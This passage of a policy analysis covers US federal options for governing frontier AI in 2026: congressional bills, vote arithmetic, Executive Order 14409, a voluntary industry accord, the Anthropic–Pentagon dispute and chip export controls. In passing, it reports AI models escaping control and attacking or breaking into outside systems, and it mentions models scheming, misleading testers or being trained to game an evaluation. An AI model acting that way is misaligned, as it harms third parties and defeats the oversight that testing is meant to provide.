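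Most of the FRONTIER Act therefore consists of disclosure and conduct rules, but this emergency power could work as a temporary release rule or development limit. Its use depends heavily on who holds office, because a secretary who didn't want to slow the industry could never make the required finding. The threshold for using it is also high. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped and that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The bill lists loss of control as a critical safety incident, so OpenAI would have had to report it. But the secretary could have halted the models only after finding an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

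The definitions also leave gaps. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) lets officials raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, those models could fall outside the law, and only Congress could extend it to cover them.

Another gap is companies with no revenue. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a LessWrong post about the June draft, gave the example of Safe Superintelligence, a startup with more than $3 billion in funding and no sales. The FRONTIER Act closes part of this gap. A developer without revenue would have to report critical incidents and obey emergency orders, but it wouldn't have to publish a safety framework. According to the same post, a year of fines at $1 million a day would come to $365 million, or about 1% of revenue for a company earning $30 billion. The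 July bill kept that rate for most violations.

The July bill would stop states from imposing new requirements for outside auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. States could still protect children, regulate how people use AI and apply their general laws to developers. State attorneys general could also choose to help enforce the federal rules.

Trahan revised the proposal in November, just after Democrats won both chambers. They no longer need Republican votes to pass a bill in the House, so they have less reason to accept preemption there. But they will still need Republican votes in the Senate, and probably Trump's signature.

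### Rival proposals

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a stricter bill in September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Department of Energy would have 90 days to start testing models for dangers such as loss of control, use as weapons and "scheming behavior". If the department asked, developers would have to hand over code and model weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine a model's behavior. Developers couldn't release a model without taking part in the program.

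That makes the bill a release rule, though a weaker one than it first appears, because developers would have to submit to the tests but their models wouldn't need a passing score. The tests would still give officials evidence that they now get only if companies volunteer it, and Congress could add a passing score later.

The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, focuses on emergencies. It would require developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). That power conflicts with the FRONTIER Act, which would make Commerce Department orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier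 model over an imminent catastrophic risk. Congress would have to choose between the two bills or rewrite both.

The SAFE AI Act, which exists only as an outline, also includes an emergency power to stop dangerous models. The power's effect will depend on who may use it, how serious the danger has to be and how long an order can last.

Senators Bernie Sanders and Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, want to go further and pause the development of advanced AI. Nuala O'Connor, a technology governance expert, told Newsweek it was uncertain whether the federal government had a legal mechanism to mandate a pause. Congress could almost certainly create one, since its power over interstate commerce covers the companies that train these models. Defining which training has to stop and what would allow it to resume would be harder.

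Some Senate Democrats also support a narrower limit on AI development. A letter from the Office of Sen. Hickenlooper (2026) suggests considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little human help. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who is challenging Chuck Schumer to lead the Senate's Democrats, wants to ban it where it could let AI agents escape human control (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). Either ban would have to legally distinguish AI that helps engineers write code from AI that improves itself.

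| Proposal | Form | Kind of control |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Mainly disclosure and conduct rules |
| FRONTIER Act | House bill | Disclosure and conduct rules, with emergency limits on release and development |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Senate bill | Release rule, without a passing mark |
| AI Kill Switch Act | House bill | Conduct rule, with emergency shutdown orders |
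| SAFE AI Act | Outline | Emergency power to stop models |
| Pause on advanced AI | Call by Sanders and Slotkin | Development limit |

### Where AI bills have stopped

Most bills never leave committee, because the chair decides which ones get a markup. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science Committee on July 23, and the bill was still pending in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Suhas Subramanyam, one of its sponsors, had pushed for a markup that month, Kelley reported.

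In the Senate, Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar couldn't agree on a safety bill to bring before Cruz's Commerce Committee, and their talks had stalled by late September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz said any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the election and the new Congress, and added, "I'm frustrated by that."

Committees have been more willing to approve bills that put no new duties on companies. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that in June the House Science Committee advanced a bill from Rep. Obernolte that would write the federal AI testing center into law. If the bill passed, a later president could not abolish the center by executive order.

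A bill that clears committee still needs time on the floor. On September 16, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to act on AI, saying that committees had already approved "dozens of bipartisan bills" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). Speaker Mike Johnson sent members home for six weeks instead. House members can get around a speaker with a discharge petition, which forces a vote if 218 of them sign it. In November 2025, a petition forced a vote on a bill to release the government's files on Jeffrey Epstein, which passed 427–1. But a petition usually has to wait until a committee has had the bill for 30 legislative days, so it could do little for a bill introduced in late July.

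The Senate can act quickly only if nobody objects. One senator can block a request to pass a bill by unanimous consent, as Republicans did with two AI safety bills that September. Otherwise the majority leader has to schedule a cloture vote, wait for it and then allow up to 30 hours of debate. Sometimes the leader has to do this twice, first to take up the bill and then to finish it. Because the Senate also has to confirm judges and pass budgets, the leader may not give a week to a bill that looks likely to fail. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders in September asking for a vote on their bill, Solender reported, but it also needed the support of 60 senators.

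A bill can also stall after passing one chamber, as the DEFIANCE Act, the deepfake bill that the Senate passed in January 2026, did in the House. The TAKE IT DOWN Act became law. The Senate passed it without objection, the House approved it 409–2, and First Lady Melania Trump campaigned for it.

### The votes in 2027

Hickenlooper's letter says that Democrats "could hold as many as 56 seats" in the Senate, counting independents who sit with them. In the House they will have at least 259. If every member votes and all the Democrats stay together, a bill needs this many Republicans:

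| Vote | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| House passage | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| Senate cloture | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Senate passage | 51 | 56 | 0 |
| Veto override, House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| Veto override, Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

Winning over four of the 44 Senate Republicans looks possible. Hawley already sponsors a stricter bill than the FRONTIER Act, and Mike Rounds of South Dakota has joined Democrats in asking the White House for a broader approach to AI safety. Overriding a veto would take 11 Senate Republicans, or 25% of them, and 31 House Republicans, or about 18%, so the Senate is probably the harder place to override one. Each Democrat who votes no, and each seat Democrats fall short of 56, adds one to the number of Senate Republicans needed.

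Cloture in the Senate takes 60 votes no matter how many senators are absent, but overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting. If six senators are absent, 63 votes are enough to override.

Congress has overridden only about 7% of regular vetoes, in which the president returns the bill with objections. Trump vetoed ten bills in his first term, and Congress overrode him once, on the defense bill for 2021, by 322–87 in the House and 81–13 in the Senate. That bill contained the National AI Initiative Act, so one of the main federal AI laws took effect over Trump's veto. But his objections had nothing to do with AI, and the vote is better evidence that members were reluctant to lose a defense bill than that they would override a president on AI.

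Supporters of safety rules therefore have to either win over 42 Republicans across the two chambers or write a bill that Trump would accept and win over four Republican senators. Trump wouldn't have to sign the bill, since it would become law if he did nothing for ten days, not counting Sundays, while Congress was in session. The second option looks easier, but it would probably require preemption, which Trump's officials have sought and many Democrats oppose. A bill with enough preemption for Trump could lose more Democratic senators than it gained Republican ones.

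People who want looser rules face a similar problem. To pass a bill that most Democrats oppose, they would need the votes of about 42 Democrats in the House and 16 in the Senate, and Democratic leaders willing to schedule it. Blocking a bill is much easier, because it takes only 41 senators to prevent cloture or 34 to sustain a veto.

Democrats could also change the Senate's practice so that a simple majority can end debate on bills, as both parties have done for nominations. Van Hollen has argued that the Senate's rules can't keep pace with AI. But while Trump is president, ending the 60-vote requirement would mainly result in bills that he vetoes. The change would be more useful in 2029 to whichever party then controlled Congress and the White House.

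### Must-pass bills and reconciliation

A must-pass bill is one that Congress has to enact, such as the defense bill it has passed every year for more than six decades. An amendment to one doesn't need its own place on the floor schedule, and a president could block it only by vetoing the whole bill.

The chip amendment to the defense bill for fiscal year 2026 shows that such a measure can pass the Senate and still fail. The amendment, called the GAIN AI Act, was an input limit on foreign buyers. Led by Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, it would have required chipmakers to offer advanced AI chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries of concern. The Senate passed its version of the defense bill, with the amendment included, 77–20 in October 2025. Nvidia lobbied against the amendment, and the negotiators who merged the Senate and House versions left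 it out of the final text that December.

Supporters of looser rules also tried to use the same bill. In November 2025 a letter from the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025) urged leaders of both parties not to use it to revive a ban on enforcing state AI laws. The negotiators left the ban out too, and Trump signed his order against state laws days later. A few senior members do this merging in private, under pressure to finish, so they tend to drop anything that might lose the bill votes. An AI amendment has the best chance if leaders of both armed services committees want it, or if nobody with influence objects.

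Members of Congress keep trying to legislate on AI. According to the Congressional Record, Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Banks filed an amendment to the defense bill for fiscal year 2027. The amendment concerns collaboration against AI security risks. Filing only makes an amendment available for consideration, and the Senate never votes on most filed amendments.

Congress could also act through a spending bill, because it can forbid an agency to spend money on something. For example, it could stop the Justice Department from paying lawyers to challenge state AI laws. Trump could veto the bill, but he would risk shutting down part of the government.

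Budget reconciliation lets the Senate pass changes to taxes and spending with a simple majority, which would remove the need for four Republican votes. The main restriction is the Byrd rule, which lets senators strike out a provision if its effect on the budget is "merely incidental" to its purpose. In 2021 the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on the rules, found that a $15 minimum wage didn't qualify. A requirement to test models before release would almost certainly fail as well. Money for the federal testing center could qualify, and so might a tax on the compute used for the largest training runs, which would be an input limit.

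In 2025, Republicans tried to pass the ten-year ban on state AI laws through reconciliation. The House passed a budget bill containing the ban by 215–214. To satisfy the Byrd rule, Cruz rewrote the ban as a condition for receiving federal broadband money, but the Senate still removed it. Republicans could use reconciliation because Trump wanted to sign the bill. A reconciliation bill doesn't need a cloture vote, but the president can still veto it, so Democrats can't rely on this route until they have a president who agrees with them.

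### Hearings and subpoenas

Congress can investigate without the president's signature. In the minority, Democrats mostly had to ask for information. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Senate Commerce, and Rounds wrote to two administration officials urging a comprehensive approach to AI safety and cyber threats, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. From January 3, Democratic committee chairs can subpoena documents and testimony, subject to each committee's rules.

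A Senate investigation of Backpage, a website that hosted ads for sex, shows what a congressional investigation can achieve. Backpage's chief executive, Carl Ferrer, refused to hand over documents about how the company screened its ads. In March 2016 the Senate voted 96–0 to sue him, and a federal judge ordered him to comply that August. The investigators reported in January 2017 that Backpage had edited ads to hide signs of child sex trafficking, and the company closed its adult section within hours. In 2018 Congress changed the law on websites' liability for trafficking.

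The investigation changed the company's behavior more than a year before any statute did, but investigators needed almost a year to get the documents. An AI developer could delay in the same way, or argue that its safety tests contain trade secrets. Committees could still learn a good deal from internal warnings about models, minutes of release decisions and unpublished test results. They could also ask the six companies that signed Trump's September accord what they have done to carry it out.

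Getting information from the administration is harder. If an official defies a subpoena, Congress can refer the case for prosecution, but the Justice Department decides whether to bring charges. The statute that the Senate used against Ferrer excludes federal officials acting in their official capacity.

Investigations also help people who want fewer rules. In March 2025 Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee, asked 16 technology companies for their communications with the Biden administration, to see whether officials had pressed them to censor AI. Companies that expect such questions have a reason to resist informal government requests about their models' output.

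### Whether to create a new committee

AI falls under so many committees that members have proposed setting up a new one. Senate Democrats were debating in late November how to establish guardrails quickly, according to Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026). Hickenlooper wants a select committee, which one chamber creates for a particular subject. Lieu has privately proposed one for the House. Van Hollen and Slotkin prefer a joint committee with members from both chambers, and Van Hollen would also bring back the Office of Technology Assessment. Schumer had been working with the incoming committee chairs on an AI agenda for January, his spokesperson said.

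Cruz objected to a new committee, which could have taken influence from his own, Commerce, but there is a good case for his position. Commerce already has staff who know the subject and the power to send bills to the floor, while most select committees can only investigate and recommend. Members could spend months arguing over who sits on a new panel, and its proposals might still have to go through existing committees. The House has also gained two AI caucuses since September, including one on safety that Moran launched with the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer, but caucuses are informal groups that cannot advance bills or issue subpoenas.

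However, select committees can succeed without formal power over legislation. The House set one up in 2023 to study competition with the Chinese Communist Party. Its leaders wrote the 2024 bill that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban, and the Energy and Commerce Committee approved it 50–0. Congress then enacted it as part of a foreign aid package. But passing a law doesn't guarantee that it will be enforced promptly, and Trump put off enforcing this one for months after he took office.

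Slotkin's model is the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. In October 1945, two months after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the Senate formed a temporary committee under Brien McMahon, a first-term Democrat from Connecticut. Its work led to the Atomic Energy Act, which President Harry Truman signed on August 1, 1946. The act put nuclear technology under a civilian commission and created the joint committee to oversee it, with nine members from each chamber.

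The joint committee was unusually strong because it could send bills to both the House and the Senate, and the law required the commission to keep it "fully and currently informed". Members served for years and came to understand a secret, technical subject. Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal's *Government of the Atom* (1963) called it probably the most powerful congressional committee in the country's history.

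The committee also came to champion the industry, pressing for more reactors and backing the 1957 Price-Anderson Act, which limited what companies would have to pay after a nuclear accident. Few other members of Congress knew enough to challenge it. By the 1970s critics were complaining that the same people were promoting nuclear power and overseeing its safety. Congress split up the commission in 1974 to separate those jobs, and in 1977 it abolished the joint committee and divided its work among several other committees.

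A joint committee on AI would face the same danger, probably to a greater degree. In 1946 the government owned the nuclear material and most of the facilities, whereas private companies own the frontier AI models and can spend money on the members who oversee them. Limiting how long members may serve would make capture by the industry less likely, but the committee would lose some expertise. Congress could also leave the power to advance bills with the existing committees, but the new committee would then lack much of what made the original effective.

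## Acting through the president and federal agencies

A president can change federal AI policy in an afternoon, while Congress took ten months to produce the Atomic Energy Act. But the president can act only within limits that the Supreme Court set more than 70 years ago.

### What a president can do without a new law

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the government to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he couldn't, because neither the Constitution nor any statute gave him that power. A president who simply ordered a company to stop training a model would face the same objection. Presidents who want to influence AI developers therefore rely mostly on four powers they already have:

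| Power | Legal basis | Possible effect on AI developers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructing agencies | The Constitution and each agency's statutes | Changes what officials test, study and enforce | Creates no new duties for companies |
| Setting purchasing terms | Procurement law, mainly an act of 1949 | Makes federal sales depend on conditions | Companies can decline to sell |
| Controlling exports | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Requires licenses to send chips or other technology abroad | Leaves use at home alone |
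| Directing production | Defense Production Act of 1950 | Puts government orders first; forces companies to give information | Needs a link to national defense |

The Defense Production Act is the most forceful of these. A president can use it to make a company accept a government contract and fill it ahead of other orders, as Trump did in March 2020 to make General Motors build ventilators. Biden based his reporting requirements on another part of the act, which lets officials demand information from industry.

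The act also lets a president allocate scarce materials. In theory, a president could use this power to impose an input limit, by sending AI chips to defense projects instead of commercial training runs. But the president would first have to find that the chips were scarce and essential to defense, and that the government couldn't get enough of them any other way. Congress wrote the act to get more goods for national defense, so it would be a strange basis for stopping a company from making something dangerous. Most of the act's powers also expire unless Congress keeps renewing them.

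Federal purchasing terms can cover many subjects, as Trump's 2025 order against "ideological dogmas" in AI models showed, but courts expect them to relate to purchasing. Several appeals courts blocked Biden's requirement that federal contractors' employees get vaccinated against Covid-19 because they didn't think the 1949 procurement act authorized it.

A president needs Congress to create a new crime or fine, to pay for a new agency, or to require every developer to get a license before releasing a model. A president also can't cancel a state law, so Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws directs federal lawyers to challenge them in court.

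### Agencies after *Loper Bright*

To make a binding rule, an agency normally publishes a proposal, takes public comments, sends the rule to the White House for review and then issues it. This process often takes more than a year. Anyone can petition an agency to make, change or repeal a rule, and the agency must give a reason if it refuses.

Most of the statutes that agencies could apply to AI are decades old, so it matters who decides what they mean. From 1984, under the *Chevron* doctrine, judges accepted an agency's reading of an unclear statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court abandoned the doctrine in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges now have to decide for themselves which reading is best. Congress can still leave a matter to an agency's discretion, but it has to do so in the statute.

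Suppose the FTC declared it an "unfair" practice to release a frontier model without an independent safety test. Under the statute, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The FTC would have to convince a judge that its reading of the statute was the best one, whereas before 2024 a reasonable reading might have been enough. The rule would almost certainly also need clear authorization from Congress. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required such authorization before an agency decides a question of vast economic and political significance, and this rule could delay the main products of companies worth trillions of dollars.

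*Loper Bright* also restricts officials who want looser or different rules. A judge would owe no special deference to the FTC's warning about chatbots built to avoid discriminatory outputs, either. The decision matters less for export controls, where Congress clearly delegated broad power, and hardly at all for voluntary programs, which impose no duties for a company to challenge in court. This is one reason voluntary programs appeal to a president who wants quick results.

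### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026, Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find complicated software flaws and work out how to exploit them, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Officials wanted to see such models before hackers could use them. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* reports that Google and Microsoft were among the companies that agreed in May to give the government access.

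Trump abandoned a signing planned for May and signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. The signed order gives the government up to 30 days with a model, down from 90 in the rejected draft but more than twice the 14 that some industry officials wanted, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The new version also gives the Secretary of Commerce a consulting role. Otherwise the text is nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on May 22, according to *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026). Industry therefore seems to have got much of what it wanted on the provision that would burden it most.

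The official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets requirements for agencies and options for developers. For example, the Department of Homeland Security had 30 days to issue binding directives on defending civilian government networks, and the Treasury had 30 days to set up a clearinghouse where companies and officials could coordinate finding and fixing software flaws.

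For developers, the process has four steps:

1. Agencies create a classified test of how well AI models can hack, and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are over it and are therefore "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is building is covered.
3. If so, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
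4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organizations such as hospitals and utilities can strengthen their defenses before attackers get similar tools.

The 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, so the public could wait longer. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* incorrectly describes them as coming before public release.

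The test measures only hacking ability. A model that could help someone make a dangerous biological virus, or that misled its testers, would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking. According to JURIST, Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, complained that the order still let companies release powerful models without meaningful review and gave no clear guidance on how to handle threats found in testing.

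Under section 3(c), nobody may treat that part of the order as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Congress could still pass a licensing law, and a president could delete the clause. But while the clause stands, officials can't cite the order as a reason to hold up a release, so the order isn't a release rule. It is closest to a voluntary disclosure rule in which only the government sees what the company discloses.

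Although the order carries no penalty for staying out, lawyers advised developers to take it seriously. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) warned that companies that stayed out could find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called the order the administration's first direct engagement with evaluating frontier models before deployment.

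### An unpublished framework

Agencies had until August 1 to define "covered frontier model," according to *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The White House finalized the voluntary framework that month but had not published it by September 10, CBS News (2026) reported. By then, several AI models had broken into outside systems. Many details of the process were confidential, according to *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026).

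By early October, officials had reviewed top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in a process that the Commerce Department manages, according to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026). Outsiders cannot tell whether a review led a company to fix or delay anything.

It makes sense to classify the test itself, because a published hacking test could help attackers, and developers could train a model to do well or badly on it. Those reasons don't apply to the rules for choosing trusted partners, which are not public either. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also objects that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, review the assessments. These centers don't depend on AI developers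 for money, but they depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would probably be better at catching technical mistakes than at resisting political pressure.

The civilian testing center, CAISSI, has a similar problem. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the next year OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test models before release. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the administration changed the name again in 2026. Neither change needed a vote in Congress because no statute establishes the center. The Associated Press has reported that CAISSI's staff answer to the White House. A serious warning can therefore reach the president's advisers quickly, but they can decide whether anyone else hears about it. Those advisers work for a president who has promised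 not to hinder the industry.

### The accord and the task force

The accord that six companies signed with Trump on September 29 covers more than hacking tests. Each company promises to monitor its models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers during training and use, and to make sure the models don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Internal teams, outside auditors and board committees check those controls. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

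The agreement creates no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding". Basu reported that Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while the White House adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that companies were "accepting responsibility". Outside commentators also disagreed. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) calls the agreement a positive step in many ways. *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) objects that it leaves companies free to define the scope of their own oversight. The agreement's wording supports Wheeler's objection, because either a thorough or a superficial audit could satisfy it.

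On the day of the signing, Trump said he was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Within a week he had launched the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton. It has 120 days from October 15, when it adopted its charter, which gives it until February 12, 2027. It also commissioned a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of AI models from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). Trump's appointees to that council in March included Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who both signed the accord. They know the subject well but have an obvious stake in what the report recommends.

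*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force told AI developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The task force's members disagree on how far to go. Curi reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles have quietly encouraged some oversight, while Sacks and the Pentagon's Emil Michael worry that a slowdown or new rules would reduce competition. Anyone lobbying the administration for or against oversight needs to know which of these officials is handling the decision.

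On December 3, the task force and the companies set their first dates, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*:

| Date | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum standards for its controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

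These deadlines cover four central goals of the accord, which *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) describes as nonbinding. They make it possible to check whether a company has acted by a set date, which the accord alone did not. But the auditors will start work up to a month before the minimum standards exist, and a company can meet every deadline without publishing its auditor's findings.

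### The case for voluntary arrangements

The best argument for this approach is that it got results while Congress was stuck. Officials were testing leading models within about four months of the June order, and the FRONTIER Act didn't get a committee vote in that time. Even if Congress had passed a testing law, agencies would have needed time to write rules, which companies could have challenged in court.

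A voluntary arrangement can also give officials access to secrets. A developer that expects a fine for every problem it admits has a reason not to look for problems, and its lawyers will want to release as little as possible. If officials promise confidentiality and don't threaten punishment, engineers may show them an unfinished model and explain their concerns about it.

Voluntary terms are also easier to change. Scott Kupor, who co-chairs the task force, told Curi that assuming "a static set of knowledge" would lead to rules with unintended consequences. Kupor used to be managing partner of Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders are major donors to the super PAC network Leading the Future, so he isn't a neutral judge. But the 10^26 threshold in Biden's order did go out of date quickly, and the NSA can revise a classified test without asking Congress.

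Kupor and other officials also think the accord will have more legal force than it appears to. If an auditor tells a company's directors that its controls are failing and the company tells investors that the controls work, the investors may be able to sue for fraud. The FTC could also treat a broken public promise as deception. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on how specific the promise is. The accord calls for "robust" controls, and it would be hard to prove that a company's controls didn't meet that standard. Securities law also compensates investors who lose money, so it wouldn't help a hospital that a model hacks.

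Self-regulation has worked in a dangerous industry before. After the Three Mile Island accident, American utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its inspectors rated each plant and shared the ratings confidentially with the heads of all the utilities, so executives with badly run plants had to face their peers. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) credits the institute with making the plants much safer. The companies had a strong reason to cooperate, because one more accident could have ruined all of them.

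But the institute had the backing of a federal regulator. The institute's inspectors criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years but didn't get the changes they wanted until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut it down in 1987. AI companies also share a reputation, but no federal body has similar power over their models.

### How they fail

Without a penalty, companies can join a program for the publicity and change little. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied Responsible Care, which the chemical industry adopted after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. They found that American companies in the program reduced their pollution more slowly than companies outside it. The program had no outside audits at the time, so the AI accord is better designed in that respect, but an audit helps only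 if a company that fails it faces consequences.

AI companies' own record on voluntary safety commitments is mixed. Seven companies made such commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023, and others joined later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on how well their public conduct matched these promises. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI had the highest at 83%. The average for protecting model weights from theft was only 17%. Companies may have done more than they made public, particularly on security, where secrecy is sensible. But outsiders can't put much pressure on a company to keep a promise if they can't tell whether it has.

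Secrecy also makes it hard to judge the government. After the December 3 meeting, the White House said that officials and companies agreed that recent AI discoveries in cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat", The Jerusalem Post reported. They may well be right, but this reassurance came partly from the companies whose models made such discoveries. Political donations are another reason for doubt. Greg Brockman, who signed the accord for OpenAI, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times. This doesn't prove that officials would treat OpenAI leniently, but secrecy would make it hard for the public to find out if they did.

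Voluntary arrangements are also easy to reverse. Even Biden's mandatory reporting requirements lasted less than 15 months. A new president could drop the accord without signing an order, and any company could leave if it decided it was falling behind a rival.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026), Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA, expects Clayton to let the companies form a self-regulatory organization like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees stockbrokers. Nguyen wants it to include AI users and public-interest groups as well as the six developers. Clayton knows the model because he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises FINRA. But FINRA can fine and expel brokers, and federal law requires nearly all brokerage firms that deal with the public to belong to it.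 An AI version would need an act of Congress to have the same power.

### The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic did not allow the military to use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that attack without human involvement. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to write AI contracts that permitted "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop its two restrictions.

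Hegseth gave the company until February 27 to agree. He said that if it refused, he would use the Defense Production Act to force it to cooperate, or label it a supply chain risk, a term officials had reserved for suppliers with ties to foreign adversaries. Amodei replied that the threats were contradictory, since one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential. When the deadline passed, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with up to six months to phase them out, and Hegseth announced that he would apply the label. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours.

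Anthropic sued in two courts. On March 26 Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked Trump's ban and the label because she thought the government had probably punished the company for criticizing it in public. On April 8 an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second version of the label, based on a different statute, so Anthropic stayed shut out of Defense Department contracts while the litigation continued. Other parts of the government moved from confronting the company to cooperating with it. By October, the Commerce Department had reviewed Anthropic's top models, and Amodei had signed the accord with Trump.

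Losing one contract was not enough to make Anthropic change its terms. The label was a much greater threat because it could also cost the company business with the many firms that supply the military. But the department could replace Anthropic quickly, so one developer's refusal did little to limit what the military could do with AI. A president who wanted stricter safeguards could use purchasing power in the same way but would face the same legal obstacle, since courts don't let the government use contracts to punish speech.

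The dispute also affects how voluntary the other arrangements are. A developer deciding whether to join a model review in the summer of 2026 knew what the administration had done to a company that turned it down that February. That probably makes companies more willing to cooperate, but it also gives them a reason to accept requests that would make their models less safe.

### Chip exports

Export controls are the one area where presidents have repeatedly set binding limits on AI without a new law. Under the Export Control Reform Act, the Commerce Department decides which goods need a license and who gets one. Presidents have used this power in both directions, sometimes within a few months:

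| Date | Decision | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Biden requires licenses to sell top AI chips to China | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Biden extends the rule to chips that Nvidia had redesigned to stay just under the limits | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Biden issues the "diffusion" rule, with limits for most countries | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Trump requires a license for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China | Tighter |
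| May 2025 | Trump drops the diffusion rule | Looser |
| July–August 2025 | Trump allows H20 sales, and Nvidia agrees to pay the government 15% of the revenue | Looser |
| December 2025 | Trump allows sales of the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese buyers, for a 25% share | Looser |

Nvidia had to write off $4.5 billion after the April decision, which Trump reversed about three months later, after Huang had lobbied him personally. The act lets a president accept either side's argument about the sales. Supporters argued that Chinese developers would otherwise build their own chips and stop depending on American ones, while opponents said the chips would help China's military and its AI companies catch up.

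Export control law does not let the government charge for an export license, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. In January 2026, the administration got around both limits by putting a 25% tariff on chips that entered the United States on their way from factories in Taiwan to buyers in China.

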